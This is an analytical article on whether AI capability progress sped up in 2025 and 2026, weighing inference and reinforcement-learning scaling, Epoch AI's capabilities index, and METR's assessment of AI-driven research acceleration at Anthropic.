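Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disputes that most recent progress came from inference scaling. Suppose a one-hour task costs $100 when a person does it and $2 when a model does. If a better model completes a two-hour task for $4, the cost doubles but is still 2% of what a person would cost, so gains like this could be repeated many times. If the model instead needs $8 for the original one-hour task, its cost rises to 8% of a person's, and gains like this have to stop when the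 model costs as much as a person.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress during 2025 was of the repeatable kind, but illustrates the argument with made-up data. A reader suggested testing this by checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks has doubled faster than the models' time horizons. Ord's result can be correct even if Redwood Research is right about 2025, because he analysed the step from a non-reasoning model to a reasoning model and did not compare successive reasoning models.

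Another argument for a slowdown is that the compute used for reinforcement learning cannot keep growing as fast as it has. Epoch AI pointed out in May 2025 that OpenAI had used ten times as much reasoning compute to train o3 as it had used for o1 four months earlier. That pace is possible only while reinforcement learning is a small part of total training compute. DeepSeek had used about 6 × 10²³ operations for R1's reinforcement learning, which cost around $1 million, while the largest training runs used more than 10²⁶. At a tenfold increase every four months, a company starting from R1's level would reach 10²⁶ in about nine months. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year.

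Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made a similar point in January 2025. He called the period a "crossover point" at which companies could make big gains quickly because they were still spending little on reinforcement learning.

An essay on an online forum in early 2026 applied this reasoning to METR's trend and forecast that the doubling time would return from about three and a half months to seven during 2026 or 2027. Two years of faster growth would still leave horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, and that tenfold difference would remain after growth slowed to its earlier rate.

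Reinforcement learning did take up a larger share of training. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 10% as much compute as pretraining for o3, and between 10% and 100% as much for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. But progress on the ECI has not slowed since then. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

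Later results support the same conclusion. GPT-5.2 Pro set the record in December 2025. If the record had then risen at the old rate of about 8 points a year, it would have reached about 161 by early September 2026. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, though in a later edition of the index. METR's suite is less useful for this comparison because the strongest models of 2026 are near the upper limit of what it can measure.

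Some forecasters changed their minds during the year. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a researcher who had expected 2026 to be a bit slower than 2025 now expects it to be considerably faster. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher no longer expects agents to fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026.

The predicted slowdown could still come in 2027, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. But if the gain came only from the switch to reasoning, it should have faded by now, and it hasn't. Either the leading companies still had room to expand reinforcement learning, or progress depended more on better methods and data than on the amount of compute used for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI mentioned the second possibility in its original forecast. Companies publish too little about their training to show which explanation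 is right.

### No comparison group after early 2025

To measure how much reasoning models contributed, we would need to know how good the best models would have become without them. We can estimate this roughly from non-reasoning models up to February 2025, when GPT-4.5 was released. Since then, almost every leading model has been a reasoning model, and companies have little reason to put their best work into any other kind.

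The estimate then depends on how we extend the non-reasoning trend. By June 2026, Epoch AI's line would reach about 144, while the line through the records since April 2024 would reach about 151. The reasoning line is at 162, so reasoning would account for 18 points in the first case and 11 in the second. Both figures assume that companies would have kept improving non-reasoning models at the same rate for another 15 months.

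Comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same family doesn't settle whether reasoning models improve faster. If they do, the gap between the two should grow by almost 8 points a year, based on Epoch AI's two trend lines. Instead it shrank from 6.6 points for DeepSeek in January 2025 to 5.7 for Qwen in July and 5.5 for Kimi in November. That looks more like a fixed gain than a faster rate of improvement, although each pair comes from a different company.

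On the other hand, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 in April 2026, 15 points more than GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for quick replies that OpenAI released 12 days later. The gap could mean that reasoning has become more valuable, or just that OpenAI built Instant to be cheap.

Turning off a model's extended reasoning doesn't recreate the missing group either, because reinforcement learning has already changed how the model answers. That would require several generations of models trained with and without reinforcement learning from the same starting point, and tested at equal cost. Ord notes that people inside the leading companies could easily work out how much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer answers, but that outsiders rarely have access to both a reasoning model and the model it was built from.

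## Did progress speed up again after late 2025?

Some analysts argue that AI progress has sped up a second time, after the speedup in 2024. The evidence comes mainly from one company, Anthropic. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. That earlier period begins within weeks of 8 April 2024, Epoch AI's best estimate for the first speedup, so METR is comparing recent progress with a period when progress was already fast.

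Epoch AI's estimate describes the record across all companies, while METR's describes one company's models on that company's own index, so multiplying the two speed-ups only shows how large the combined claim is. If both applied to the same index, progress would now be about 3.5 times as fast as before 2024 (1.85 × 1.9).

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic calculates an internal version of the ECI, which METR calls the AECI. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines these results with Epoch AI's public data. The two sets of results have little overlap, so a model's AECI can't be compared directly with its score on the public index.

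To detect a speed-up, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the rate has not changed. The ratio does not depend on the units of the scale, so the sparse overlap with public scores affects it less than it affects the level of the scores.

Soon after a suspected break, the ratio depends heavily on one or two models. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year, and six months after the break a company releases a model 5 points above the trend. The index has then risen 12.5 points in half a year, or 25 a year, so the ratio is 1.7. If later models stay 5 points above the old trend, the gain after a full year is 20 points and the ratio falls to 1.3. A one-time jump should therefore produce a high ratio that shrinks as new models come out.

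### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released a system card describing the abilities and risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model was a large advance on Anthropic's earlier ones, and people disagreed about whether it was a one-time jump or the start of faster progress.

An essay on an online forum suggests that the model's size may have caused the jump. It speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations to train the model. That roughly matches the long-run trend in training compute for the industry's largest models, but it could be well above Anthropic's own trend. Leaked information also placed the model in a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If size explains the jump, progress should slow again once Anthropic's compute returns to its trend. The essay also suggests that Anthropic may optimise more for its internal benchmarks, which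 would make the jump look larger on the AECI than on Epoch AI's index.

The public index showed a smaller change. In May, Marcus cited a chart that Ramez Naam had published a month earlier, in which Mythos was not far off the ECI trend.

Later estimates of the speed-up for Anthropic's models did not shrink, as they would be expected to if there had been only a single leap. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to thezvi, and the card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR then estimated it at 1.9. As Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, METR's figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 figure because METR included new models that Anthropic had not yet released.

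### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A slope ratio shows how much faster scores are rising but not why. Anthropic also had to judge whether AI was speeding up its research, and by how much. In August it said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

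In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier judgment of this kind, finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

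The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters in practice because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

### METR's assessment

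METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of the question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time researchers inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

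They also had scores for models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

METR estimates that the AECI of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Globaia dashboard gives the two rates as about 15 and 29 points a year. With an earlier rate of 15, the confidence interval corresponds to a recent rate of 22 to 42 points a year.

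METR also considers other evidence and concludes overall that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and Brinsa attributes it to most of the METR staff on the project.

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 assumes that the main analysis is set up correctly. According to Bot Mutiny, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no second speed-up. METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore a better guide to what is known than the confidence interval.

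How analysts date unreleased models could affect the result. Suppose a model finishes training in October 2026, a year after the break, and scores 29 points above the level at the break. The rate is 29 points a year if an analyst dates the model by the end of its training, but 25 if the analyst uses a release date two months later, which lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.7. A fair comparison must date old and new models in the same way.

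METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated and that the company's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Slow earlier progress would make the second speed-up look bigger than it was, and the flat year after GPT-4 can do the same for the first.

### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. That is outside the main estimate's confidence interval, so the choice of baseline models matters.

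Globaia describes two readings. If Anthropic trailed the leading companies in 2025, part of its later progress was catching up, which is usually easier than advancing the frontier. The figure of 1.4 would then be closer to the truth. But if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, those models' scores would overstate their ability, making the combined baseline too high and 1.4 too low.

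The catch-up needed is not implausibly large. With a baseline of 15 points a year, a ratio of 1.9 means a gain of about 29 points in a year, and a ratio of 1.4 means a gain of 21. The difference is eight points, or about half a year of progress at the old rate.

A change in the mix of companies can make total revenue grow faster even if no single company's growth speeds up. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate moved towards Anthropic's as its share of the total grew.

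In an invented example, OpenAI starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while Anthropic starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth has sped up. Todd thinks an acceleration led by Anthropic may have begun, but that it is too early to tell. The outcome depends on whether Anthropic can maintain its growth rate once it accounts for most of the combined revenue.

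The same question arises for capability, although, unlike revenue, the capability record belongs to one model at a time. A fast-improving company can raise the industry's rate of progress only if it catches up with the leader and then keeps improving as fast as it did before.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR attributes most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Bot Mutiny describes this as a guess that METR considers substantially uncertain.

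METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so it ruled this out as a cause. This counts against the forum essay's explanation of the Mythos jump, at least for the year as a whole, although a single model could still have been unusually large.

Employees' estimates of their own productivity are much weaker evidence. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that. According to Infobae, METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

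Simple arithmetic shows why the two can differ so much. If AI makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/12)

The factor reaches 2 when s is about 55%. If researchers became 12 times as fast at slightly more than half of the work, the company would only double its pace, because the remaining work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, would take as long as before.

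The timing also suggests AI was not the only cause. Anthropic has rated how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does most of a task from a high-level request and a person approves the result. Globaia gives the share as 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August 2026. The break in METR's analysis comes in October 2025, well before that rise. AI was already helping with most kinds of work by August 2025, so it could have contributed earlier, but METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

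Outsiders cannot check the rest of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Bot Mutiny reports that the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

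Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that describing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

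Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the public version "is missing too much" and reports criticism that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, but acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed their work. Anthropic's agreement with the conclusions adds little independent support because Anthropic supplied the data.

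### What the public index shows

Epoch AI's public index shows no sign of a second break up to June 2026. The records set by reasoning models follow one straight line from September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was also within the expected range.

The next record was Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's September trend line predicted 168 for mid-November, and the new score was just inside its 90% band. The rise from Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June would mean growth of about 26 points a year, not far from METR's 29.

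But those scores come from different editions of the index, and Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in September and scores 122 on Globaia's chart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130, so GPT-4 is now eight points below it instead of about four. The new method stretched at least the lower end of the scale. If it also stretched the upper end, some of the November jump comes from the change in method.

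In a rough comparison within the new edition, the index rose by about 18 points a year between its two fixed scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 in June 2024 and GPT-5 at 150 in August 2025. It then rose by about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. These rates are almost the same, but the first period includes the one-time jump when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models alone rose by 14 points a year in the older edition, and the recent rate is about 1.3 times that.

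The public index therefore fits METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers better than the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. It also lags behind the internal data, because Epoch AI can score models only after outsiders get access to them. If Anthropic's unreleased models are as strong as the AECI indicates, the public index should rise unusually fast as the company releases them. Claude Fable 5.2 may be the first sign of this, but it is a single model.

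### Benchmarks and work inside the companies

Faster gains on benchmarks may not mean equally fast gains in real work. Naam argues that tests with automatic pass-or-fail grading favor well-defined tasks and leave out most of the messiness of real research. As evidence, he cites the length of real tasks inside OpenAI that AI could complete with 80% success. From June to October 2026, it grew far more slowly than would be expected from METR's trend or from AI 2027, a widely read forecast in which AI systems take over AI research.

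This is a serious objection to extrapolating from benchmarks, but it does not contradict METR's estimate. Naam's data come almost entirely from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not published data of the same detail and quality. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and only well-specified tasks. Both could be right if AI is improving quickly at tasks a program can check and more slowly at the rest.

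Even then, faster benchmark gains might not speed up research equally if, as Naam objects, research depends on judgment that AI acquires slowly. In METR's November tests, public models were also weaker at judgment. But Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them, and it can speed up research that way without making the hardest decisions.

### A feedback loop or a one-time change?

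METR saw no clear evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this because its view changed several times during the project. If AI is already speeding up AI research, better models could speed it up further, and each improvement would bring the next one sooner. People call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote AI 2027, added METR's result to its own model of AI progress on 10 November. According to Globaia's summary, the group starts from a doubled pace and attributes 80% of the gain to AI, which implies that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This matches 2^0.8, or 1.74, the result if the effects of the different causes are multiplied together. That estimate is about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Three months earlier, even the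 group's most bullish forecaster had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance.

All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system that can do all of an AI company's coding and match the research judgment of the company's best people. They call their analysis highly preliminary. The blogger thezvi agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasts should move in this direction, but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns that some people are overreacting.

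Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman, writing for Scheme, object that a one-time change fits METR's data as well as a feedback loop does. Progress might have doubled in speed once, for example because AI tools became useful, and then stayed at the new speed. Or one unusually large training run might have lifted the scores, while progress really sped up by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5. In that case they expect superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027.

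These possibilities imply very different results for 2027. The table converts the forecasts, as described by Globaia, into AECI points at the old rate of 15 a year.

| Explanation | Years of earlier progress made in 2027 | AECI points gained in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run, with a small lasting speed-up | 1.2 to 1.5 | 18 to 23 |
| Pace doubled once and then held | 2 | 30 |
| Feedback loop, in the AI Futures model | 4 to 5 | 60 to 75 |

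The unreleased models and METR's finding on training compute are both some evidence against the first explanation, a single lift. After a single lift, later models should have lowered the measured ratio, but adding the unreleased ones raised it from 1.7 to 1.9. Neither result does much to distinguish the second explanation, a steady faster pace, from the third, a loop, because the two would look alike if the loop had only just begun.

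The case for a feedback loop therefore rests on a theory of how AI affects research rather than on a visible acceleration in recent scores. The theory is plausible, and METR considers the risk of further acceleration significant. But a year of data includes too few models to show whether the pace is still rising, and the break between the slower and faster periods is also uncertain.

The last two explanations' predictions for mid-2027 would differ by at least 15 points on the AECI if the loop added its gains evenly over the year, and by less if most of them came late. Anthropic would need harder benchmarks to measure gains that large. McCandlish has promised a separate Anthropic analysis of how fast its models are improving. To test the loop, outsiders would also need scores for unreleased models and the dates those models finished training.
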